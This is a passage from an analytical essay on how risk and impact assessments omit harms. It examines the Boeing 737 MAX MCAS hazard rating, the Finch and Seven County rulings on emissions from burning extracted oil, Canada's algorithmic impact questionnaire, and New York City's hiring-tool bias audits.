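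Boeing had reason to doubt this from the start. In 2012 simulator tests, one pilot dealt with the problem in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who reported the tests asked whether the team should keep the hazardous rating or "step up to catastrophic", since some pilots might not react quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower rating. Between 2015 and 2018 it recorded the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS, but the committee found no evidence that anyone sent it to the FAA.

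Two pilots are too few to show how often a crew would be slow, but a small proportion of slow crews is enough to change the class. If *f* is the chance per flight hour that a sensor falsely triggers MCAS, and *q* is the chance that the crew responds too late, then

chance of a catastrophe per flight hour = f × q

Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 200,000 flight hours. If every crew responds in time, as Boeing in effect assumed, *q* is zero and the failure is rare enough for the major class. If one crew in a hundred is too slow, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 20 million per flight hour, which is 50 times the FAA's limit. The design would also break the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

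The FAA was partly responsible for that assumption, because its own guidance treated a response within a few seconds as normal. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, could find no studies that supported the guidance. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the multiple alarms that a false sensor reading sets off, so the test pilots had an easier task than the pilots on the accident flights.

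Boeing also made MCAS more powerful after the early assessments. In March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated the preliminary safety assessment to describe the changes.

Engineers did discuss what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and decided that it would be no worse than a single activation. But Indonesian investigators found that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move. The engineers had judged each activation separately, although the danger came from their combined effect. They recorded their reasoning in an email about a pilots' meeting but left it out of the formal certification documents, where the FAA might have questioned it.

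These records contain honest mistakes as well as missed warnings. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. When another brought up faulty sensor data in June 2016, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The colleague was wrong, but doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. The programme's chief engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, and that he learned of the ten-second result only while preparing for his interview.

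### Avoiding the word "new"

The clearest evidence of motive concerns how Boeing described MCAS. In May 2013, employees met to discuss whether to present it as a new function or as part of Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser. An entry in the company's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The costs would come from changes to manuals and training. According to the minutes, circulated in June, emphasising a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

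Training mattered because Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX with no more than "Level B" training, which they could do on a computer without a flight simulator. In an email that same May, Teal listed the addition of MCAS among the concerns about meeting this goal. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, approved the plan for describing MCAS.

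The label made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would challenge the hazard class, though it did not directly change the class. FAA staff write "issue papers" on features that need special attention, and none of the 88 they wrote for the 737 MAX was specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the system, and that such a paper would probably have identified the danger of the stabiliser overpowering the pilot's controls. The FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. The documents on MCAS reached separate groups within the agency, which made the system's effects hard to see as a whole.

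The effort to limit pilot training also weakened the basis for the hazard class. The engineer who reported the simulator tests in 2012 had asked whether pilots who were trained in MCAS, or knew about it, would react quickly enough. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

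Boeing rejects the accusation that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and described it as new. Boeing said it had also told regulators about the expansion to lower speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the revised system in test flights. As for the 2013 meeting, the company pointed out that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the manuals left MCAS out to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

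Boeing's answer is partly correct. The committee's staff accept that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, and that calling it part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. The FAA's own draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. Boeing's explanation of why it chose that description is much weaker, because the 2013 minutes give cost and extra scrutiny as the reasons and do not mention sparing pilots unnecessary detail. No comparable record shows that anyone chose the major or hazardous rating to save money.

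### The criminal case

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need. In a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while a company meets certain conditions, Boeing admitted concealing changes to MCAS from that group, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021). The company agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. The head of the Justice Department's criminal division said Boeing's employees "chose the path of profit over candor", as quoted in The Star's *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021).

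Boeing's admission is strong evidence of concealment, but it is narrower than the public argument about the crashes. It covers only what the company told the officials responsible for training, and does not establish that Boeing falsified the hazard class or that any individual was guilty. Deccan Herald reported that lawyers for Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, said he had not misled regulators. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

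In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement and negotiated a guilty plea, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected it. In May 2025 the Justice Department made a new deal not to prosecute. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. In November O'Connor dismissed the charge. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety, but concluded that he had no authority to block it.

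The victims' families asked a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to intervene. In March 2026 it agreed with O'Connor that the department had not violated their rights (Fifth Circuit, 2026), and in May it refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it complies with the 2025 deal, ch-aviation reported. The courts were deciding whether they could stop prosecutors from dropping the charge, so their rulings did not clear Boeing on the facts.

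### Different evidence, similar gaps

The Nimrod and 737 MAX assessments both used open lists, meaning the assessors had to find the hazards themselves. In both cases they found the hazard that mattered but misjudged how likely or how severe it was. A fixed list with a line for "fire near hot pipes" or "false sensor reading" would have added nothing.

The evidence about motive differs between the two cases. For the Nimrod, it shows that people rushed the work and failed to read it, and that BAE hid how much remained unfinished. For the 737 MAX, Boeing's own minutes show employees choosing a description because a more candid one might bring extra cost and scrutiny. That comes close to strategic omission, and the 2021 admission strengthens the case about training. The motive behind the hazard class is harder to judge. Some engineers knew about the ten-second result, but the managers who approved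 the design told investigators that they didn't, and the FAA's guidance encouraged everyone to expect a quick response.

A fairly simple disclosure would have exposed each error. If BAE had put the number of open hazards on the first page of its report, the ministry's team could hardly have signed it off as complete. Boeing's engineers had already written down that the failure was hazardous after about four seconds and catastrophic after more than ten. Their rating depended on that condition, so the FAA needed to see the two together.

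### "Major accidents" and slow disease

Both assessments were about sudden disasters and were not meant to count harm that builds up slowly, such as hearing loss among ground crew. In some industries, such as British offshore oil and gas, the law makes this limit explicit by requiring safety cases only for "major accidents". The government introduced offshore safety cases after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Haddon-Cave later presented the lessons of the Nimrod at the offshore industry's conference marking 25 years since the fire.

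The current rules, the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, define a major accident to include a fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that causes death or serious injury, or has significant potential to do so. Major structural damage with similar consequences also counts, as do certain diving emergencies and any other work-related event that kills or seriously injures five or more people. Serious environmental damage counts if it results from one of these events.

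This definition excludes slow occupational disease because such disease does not come from an event. A worker who develops cancer after years of breathing small amounts of benzene, or who gradually goes deaf beside a compressor, has not been in a major accident. Even if fifty workers lose their hearing over twenty years, their cases do not count as a major accident, because no single event injured five of them.

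Other laws cover these harms. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 require employers to assess and control exposure to dangerous substances, and in some cases to monitor workers' health. Separate regulations cover noise and asbestos, and a general duty to assess risks at work covers much of the rest. Omitting these harms from the safety case is therefore defensible, because Parliament has assigned the task to someone whom the people writing the safety case can identify.

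The two kinds of harm still do not get equal scrutiny. An offshore installation cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. An employer normally keeps its assessment of chemical exposure on file, and an inspector may ask to see it. The regulator can therefore catch a mistake about explosion risk before work begins, but may not see a mistake about benzene exposure until workers fall ill.

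## Environmental reviews of oil projects: whether emissions from burning the oil count

Environmental reviews have left out most of the climate damage from oil by covering only the production site, whereas British offshore safety cases leave out slow disease by counting only harm that comes from an event. A company that wants to drill usually has to describe the project's environmental effects before the authorities decide. Drilling and pumping release some carbon dioxide, but customers release far more when they burn the oil elsewhere. Within a year of each other, the highest courts of Britain and the United States considered whether a review must cover what happens before or after the project itself. Both countries used an open-ended list of effects to consider. The British judges ruled that emissions from burning the oil belonged on the list, while the American judges left such choices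 largely to the agency writing the review.

### The boundary at Horse Hill

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned a well site at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport. The developer wanted to expand from two wells to six and produce about 3.3 million tonnes of oil over 20 years. British rules based on a European directive required it to first carry out an environmental impact assessment covering the project's "direct and indirect significant effects" on the climate, among other things.

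The council at first recommended that the developer consider the "global warming potential of the oil and gas" from the site, but the developer counted only the greenhouse gases released inside the site boundary. It said that burning the oil was not part of the development, that the site's operators did not control it, and that planners could assume other regulators would deal with it. Jessica Salder, the council officer who reviewed the study, accepted this explanation, and the planning committee gave permission in September 2019.

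Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the decision in court. During the case Salder worked out the missing figure herself, by multiplying the expected output by a published conversion factor:

3.3 million tonnes of oil × 3.22 = 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

The developer had reported 140,958 tonnes of emissions and called the effect on the climate "negligible", but it had left out about 75 tonnes for every tonne it counted.

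### Is burning the oil an effect of drilling for it?

Lord Leggatt, writing for three of the five judges, treated this as a question of causation. Lawyers often start with the "but for" test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test is weak because most events have a great many causes in that sense. The link at Horse Hill was much stronger, because extraction was both necessary and sufficient for the emissions. Without the wells the oil would stay in the ground, and both sides agreed that any oil extracted would inevitably be burnt as fuel. Lord Leggatt called this "the strongest possible form of causal connection".

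All of the developer's reasons failed under this analysis. The directive set no geographical limit, and carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever people release it. The operators controlled the emissions, since they could prevent all of them by leaving the oil underground. Nobody had identified another regulator who would stop people burning the oil, and a planner must describe a harm even if they expect somebody else to reduce it.

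The High Court judge had worried that if an oil company must count its customers' emissions, a company that makes aircraft parts might have to count the fuel burned on every future flight. Lord Leggatt replied that steel and components can go into many products, whose later use nobody can predict when the factory applies for permission. The directive covered only "likely" effects, and he thought a review should not include conjecture. Crude oil was different because everyone knew it would be burned. This part of the ruling relied on the parties' agreement on that point. Refiners turn some crude into plastics, bitumen and lubricants, so a future developer could reasonably argue for a lower figure, though hardly for zero.

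Lord Sales, with whom Lord Richards agreed, read the words "effects of a project" more narrowly. The directive already covered effects on climate, and a 2014 amendment added an explicit reference to greenhouse gas emissions. He thought European officials would have said so clearly if they had meant that to include all emissions from customers' use of a product. He also thought it constitutionally inappropriate for a county council to decide based on its own views about emissions so far from the site, because national governments set carbon targets and energy policy. Lord Leggatt answered that the review only supplies information. The council could still approve the wells, and if councils could not handle such reviews, the government could give the job to a national body.

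The Court of Appeal had held that each council could judge for itself whether the connection between drilling for oil and burning it was close enough for the emissions to count. According to its press summary, the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach, which would have allowed two councils to lawfully reach opposite conclusions about identical wells.

The developer knew about the emissions, because the council had asked for them in writing, and counting them would have made it harder to call the climate effect "negligible". This does not prove that the developer left them out strategically. It published its boundary and its reasons, so Finch could challenge them. Across the three courts, five of the nine judges who heard the case thought that the council had acted lawfully. The omission was also in line with common practice. Lord Sales quoted a 2012 European Commission document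 reporting that assessors "rarely covered in detail" the indirect effects of projects, including the effects of the products those projects made. When so many unrelated assessors leave the same gap, their method is probably the cause.

### How American regulators worded the duty

President Nixon signed the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) at the start of 1970. It requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve a project that would significantly affect the environment. Congress originally required the statement to cover "the environmental impact of the proposed action" but did not specify how remote an effect agencies had to consider.

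In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that required agencies to cover indirect effects, which occur later or farther away but are "still reasonably foreseeable". Agencies also had to cover cumulative impacts, meaning the project's effects added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. The Council explained that such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". That wording covers both diffuse and slow harm, and an agency that followed it could not dismiss a project's contribution just because it was small.

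The 1978 rules also required an agency that could not obtain information that mattered to its choice to describe the worst case and say how probable it was. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied this to a plan for an oil port in Texas and required an analysis of a supertanker losing its entire cargo in Galveston Bay. Agencies complained that opponents could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced the requirement with a duty to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" significant harms. These included unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture.

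The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. State wildlife officials feared that development could cut the herd by more than half, and an appeals court faulted the Forest Service for not analysing the worst case. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The worst-case duty came from the Council's regulations, not the Act, so the Council could replace it. Justice Stevens added that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions, and Lord Leggatt later made a similar point about the British rules.

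The duty to count cumulative effects was also in the regulations, so each new administration could change it. In 2020, under President Trump, the Council deleted it and told agencies to generally ignore effects that were remote in time or place or came at the end of a long causal chain. The Council restored the duty in 2022, under President Biden. In 2023, Congress amended the Act itself and limited reviews to "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects", without mentioning cumulative ones. In 2025, after President Trump returned to office, the Council withdrew all of its NEPA regulations, including the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which had stayed in them since 1978.

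### The Utah railway

The withdrawal took effect in April 2025, about seven weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted a new freight railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope* gives its length as 88 miles. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved it in December 2021 after producing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages.

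Unlike the Horse Hill study, the Board's statement estimated the emissions from burning the oil. They could reach 53 million tonnes a year, five times Horse Hill's lifetime total. The dispute was about the extra drilling that the railway would encourage and the extra refining, much of it on the Gulf Coast. The Board had mentioned these effects but not analysed them fully, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2023 that it should have done so.

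The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not participating. Justice Kavanaugh gave two grounds in the majority opinion. First, judges owe agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail, and should accept any choice within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Second, the appeals court had misread the Act. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the Board did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects that were "separate in time or place" from the railway.

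Under this ruling, an agency must still consider the distant effects of its own project, such as pollution that flows down a river and kills fish many miles away. But if a new highway might lead somebody to build houses nearby, the agency need not study the effects of the houses, even if it can foresee them. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the separate project breaks the legal chain of causation. Lord Leggatt had taken almost the opposite view of refining, which he considered just a stage that the oil would certainly pass through.

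The rulings differ partly because Surrey was deciding whether to let a company extract oil, while the Board was deciding whether to let one carry it. New wells in Utah would depend on oil companies, landowners and other regulators, and the Board did not know where the companies would drill. Lord Leggatt might have grouped some of the wells' effects with those of the steel in his example. The rulings conflict more clearly on who decides whether something is an effect of the project. In Britain a court decides, and the agency has discretion over later questions, such as how likely or significant the effect is, while an American agency also has discretion over what counts as an effect.

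Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result but on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board was not responsible for the effects of producing or using the oil because the law did not let it reject a railway over the products customers would send on it. Her argument follows *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, a 2004 decision that agencies need not analyse effects they have no authority to prevent. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that the majority also reaffirmed that case.

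The two lines of reasoning could lead to different results at another agency, such as one whose officials can refuse to lease federal land for drilling because of the climate. Justice Sotomayor's reasoning would give those officials no excuse for ignoring the emissions from burning the oil. Under the majority's reasoning, they could still argue that refineries and power stations are separate projects, and a judge would start by deferring to that argument. Agencies also risk less than before by leaving something out because, as Perkins Coie points out, a court that finds a review inadequate can now send it back for more work without always cancelling the approval in the meantime.

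American agencies now work from the Act, their own procedures and this ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025) describes the remaining duty as identifying "reasonably foreseeable significant environmental effects". An agency may still choose to count the emissions from burning oil, as the Board did, but opponents will find it hard to force an agency to do so.

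### How long a review can get

A review that followed every consequence of a project would never end, because effects may spread "like ripples in a pond", as Mayer (2025) puts it in *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions*. Somebody has to decide which effects are too remote to assess. American agencies had some reason to think that nobody had set such a limit. The Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged more than 600 pages. Two lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights, argue in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that an "over-inflated NEPA" had held back the economy and often put an end to projects.

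Fear of being sued gives agencies a reason to write too much, because they cannot tell which missing topic a judge will object to. The appeals court still found gaps in the Utah railway's 3,600-page statement. More than three years passed between the Board's approval and the Supreme Court's ruling, longer than the Board had spent on its review. In the 2023 amendments, Congress limited most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and set a deadline of two years. The page limit excludes appendices, so agencies can comply by moving material there.

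The averages overstate the delay the reviews themselves cause, because a project may also be waiting for money, a new design or other permits. They are also weak evidence that estimating emissions from burning oil takes long. Salder estimated those at Horse Hill with one multiplication. The length of reviews is a much better reason to leave out predictions of which wells people will drill because of a railway, and how each will affect local air and water. A short review could reasonably omit those predictions and still include the 10.6 million tonnes from burning Horse Hill's oil.

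### Why one project's share always looks small

Climate damage is a clear example of a diffuse, slow harm. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so its effects reach everyone, and much of it stays there for centuries. Nobody can trace a particular flood or failed harvest to a particular well. Lord Leggatt similarly wrote that there is "no correlation" between where people release greenhouse gases and where others feel the effects.

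An assessor who has counted the emissions can therefore still make them look trivial by choosing what to compare them with.

| Measure of Horse Hill's 10.6 million tonnes | Result |
|---|---|
| Compared with the emissions at the site | 75 times as large |
| Average year's share of world carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | About 1 part in 70,000 |
| Eventual warming | About 5 millionths of a degree Celsius |
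| Worldwide damage at $190 a tonne | About $2 billion |
| Damage per person now alive | About 25 cents |

The warming figure uses the central estimate of 0.45 degrees per trillion tonnes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The damage figure uses a 2023 estimate from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Other estimates of damage per tonne are far lower or higher, but most would leave the same contrast between a loss of 25 cents, which nobody would notice, and a $2 billion loss in one place, which would be a major disaster.

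Dividing a project's emissions by world emissions shows how much of the global problem it causes, which is bound to be close to zero. An authority deciding on a project needs to know how much harm it would add. Any threshold based on shares can also let every project pass if emissions are split among enough projects. If regulators ignore projects responsible for less than 0.1 per cent of world emissions, 1,001 projects of equal size could produce all the world's emissions and regulators would ignore every one.

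National totals have a similar effect. The developer at Horse Hill had compared its site emissions with the UK's carbon budget, the legal limit on the country's emissions over five years. Lord Leggatt thought that nobody could have dismissed the full figure as negligible "in that way". He was perhaps too confident. If the 10.6 million tonnes were spread evenly over 20 years, five years' worth would equal about 0.14 per cent of the budget for 2023 to 2027, and a developer might well call that negligible too.

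Developers have a better argument, known as substitution, that somebody else will produce the oil if they do not. This is partly true. Lord Leggatt cited a United Nations report which found that each barrel left in the ground in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. At that rate, Horse Hill's net addition to emissions would fall to between 2.1 and 6.4 million tonnes, and the lower figure is still 15 times what the developer counted.

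### Jackdaw and Rosebank

British officials faced these arguments again over Jackdaw, a North Sea gas field that Shell was developing. In May 2022, before the Finch ruling, the UK government's *Regulation 14(3) Secretary of State Decision* (2022) concluded that the project would not have "any significant effects on the environment". Greenpeace challenged the approval. In January 2025 Scotland's Court of Session ruled against the approvals for both Jackdaw and the Rosebank oilfield, but gave the government time to reconsider.

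Shell's subsidiary then submitted an assessment that compared Jackdaw's downstream emissions with world emissions and carbon budgets. The offshore environmental regulator, OPRED, replied that September in its *Notice Under Regulation 12(1)* (2025) that such a comparison would not "on its own provide a meaningful expression of the global effect", because any single project's emissions are tiny compared with the world total. OPRED told the company to assess cumulative effects, and to compare the project with the current state of the climate and with plans for reducing global emissions. To rely on substitution, the company would need evidence that its gas would replace imports and that nobody else would buy the gas it displaced.

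World emissions are already causing serious harm, so if cumulative assessment counts every project as part of that total, every project is significant and the label no longer helps to choose between them. Comparing a project with a plan for cutting emissions is more informative, but someone must then decide how much of the remaining oil and gas each country may produce. British courts have mostly left such judgements to officials. Knox and Wolfgramm-King (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, describe a ruling on the expansion of Luton Airport in which the High Court let the decision-maker choose the benchmarks for judging emissions. They also report that a court upheld a round of offshore licensing although the government had not counted downstream emissions in its assessment of the overall plan. The duty from Finch therefore applies when a company asks to produce oil or gas from a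 field, but did not apply at the earlier licensing stage.

The Energy Secretary agreed to the Jackdaw gas field on 19 October 2026, according to *Waiting or Pushing?* (Hilson, 2026), and the government announced the decision two days later. The press release, *Jackdaw gas field gets green light* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026), confirms that North Sea operators must now consider the effects of burning what they extract. It lists energy security, jobs and an estimated £2.9 billion for the economy as benefits, and reports the minister's view that Jackdaw would not prevent the UK from meeting its carbon limits. That view is a version of the share argument, since hardly any single field could make the UK miss those limits.

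Finch guaranteed only that ministers and the public would see the emissions before anyone approved the project, not that the outcome would be different. Ministers have yet to decide on Rosebank, a much larger field. The official register still listed it as under review on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Says Rosebank Decision Will Come Soon Amid Delay Reports* (2026).

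## Fixed questions for algorithms: Canada's questionnaire and New York City's bias audits

The oil cases were about whether a particular harm belonged on an open list. A government can settle that question in advance by fixing the list. Canada's federal government has done this for software that helps officials make decisions about people, and New York City for software that helps employers choose whom to hire.

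### Canada's questionnaire

A Treasury Board directive introduced in 2019 requires Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version as an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Most of the risk questions are multiple choice, and the answers earn points.

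| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, dignity, income, ecosystems, reversibility |
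| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, accuracy, bias |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The mitigation questions cover matters such as consultation, privacy and appeals, and are worth up to 77 points. If *R* is the raw risk score and *M* is the mitigation score, the final percentage is

R / 169, if M is below 80 per cent of 77

0.85 × R / 169, if M is 80 per cent of 77 or more

A result of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high), and above 75 is Level IV (very high).

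Suppose a department wants software to sort applications for a benefit. The department's answers score 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 24 for impact and 32 for data. The total is 90, or 53 per cent of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, just over the 80 per cent mark, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III.

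The level determines how much outside review and human involvement the directive requires. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool gives a raw score of 30 and a Level I rating under an earlier version of the questionnaire. At that level, the department did not have to get peer review or notify the people affected.

Under these weights, data questions can earn more points than questions about impact on people and the environment. A system with the highest possible score for impact, and no points for anything else, would reach only 31 per cent and count as "moderate". No real system would produce those answers, but the example shows that a single total can hide a severe harm in one area.

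Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score. If the team in the example had no mitigation credit and could not answer questions worth six of its 90 points, it would drop from Level III to Level II. An unknown risk therefore adds as little as possible to the score, much like a row missing from a risk table. The drafters do require a second assessment before launch, when the team should know more.

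### Systems without an assessment

The questions are fixed, but departments still have to decide whether they must answer them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the duty to tools that make or support an "administrative decision", one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada (2021) text also exempted national security systems and covered only systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* later extended the duty to internal services such as hiring.

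Researchers compiled a register of 303 government uses of AI, but departments had published only 18 assessments, they wrote in 2024 in The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The government responded that the directive requires an assessment where AI "can have significant impacts", for example by helping to make administrative decisions, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

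The Canadian government launched an official AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, and found that 86 per cent were for internal use. Many of these systems probably need no assessment, since a tool that summarises documents for staff may not affect anybody's rights. But the fields the paper lists for each entry do not include a link to an assessment or a reason for not having one, so readers cannot tell whether a system is exempt or has been neglected. The law professor Teresa Scassa had recommended links to assessments when the register was still a proposal. She noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)".

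### Waiting for a visa

A published assessment can miss a harm too. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the assessment of software that sorts temporary visa applications. The immigration department rated the system Level II overall but said it had "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. One reason it gave was that the software can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an applicant.

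The researchers compared this with posts on five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, where applicants often worried about delay. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents to arrive before the birth. The questionnaire covers how long a decision's effects last, but these people were suffering before they had a decision. Delay is a slow harm, and it is also diffuse when it affects many thousands of applicants.

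The posts are weak evidence against the software. Only about 5 per cent of them came from discussions specific to temporary visas, and none shows that the sorting made anyone wait longer. The sorting may well have shortened the wait for people with simple applications. The department could have settled the question by reporting waiting times for each group before and after it introduced the system. But the form gave it little reason to do this, because only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer.

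Canadian officials revise the list of questions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* describes a first version with around 57 questions, compared with 106 today. The government's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* explains that periodic reviews "are not intended to be exhaustive". They are meant to keep up with trends in AI while gradually refining the text so that departments can interpret and follow it. That is a fair reason not to rewrite the form every year, but a newly recognised harm then has to wait for a later revision.

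### The impact ratio

New York City's list is much shorter. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, as set out in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

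impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination in effect. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, provided the employer publishes the figure.

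Auditors must also test combinations of sex and race, but they may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the city's example, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American or Alaska Native women, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group. The group makes up 0.7 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor could leave out the only ratio that would raise concern.

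Leaving out the ratio for such a small group makes statistical sense. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90, so the figure is mostly noise. The auditor must also document the exclusion by publishing the group's numbers and justifying the omission. But a group this small will be small in almost every audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that published audits left out a fifth of all ratios because the group was too small, mostly for Indigenous groups. Fifty audits with 17 women each would cover 850 women, enough for a meaningful comparison, but the city keeps no central collection of audits from which to combine the numbers.

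If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss bias among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

### Why age and disability are missing

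The required tests cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites a study of the public comments on the city's rules that linked these gaps to industry lobbying. The city instead explained that its categories are the ones employers already use in reports to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and that its calculations match the commission's guidelines.

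Using familiar categories saves work and makes results easier to compare. This is a better reason for leaving out disability than for leaving out age, because disability takes many forms and applicants often prefer not to disclose it. An auditor could compare applicants under 40 with those 40 and older, since federal protection against age discrimination begins at 40. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination included both characteristics.

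The omission of age matters in practice. Wright and colleagues note that the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, was about age. The company's software had automatically rejected older applicants, which other laws already prohibited, but an auditor who performed every test in Local Law 144 could have given the same software a clean report.

The rule sets out what an audit must include "at a minimum", so auditors can examine more. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 of them in 44 reports, and nearly every one covered only the required groups.

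### Deciding that the law does not apply

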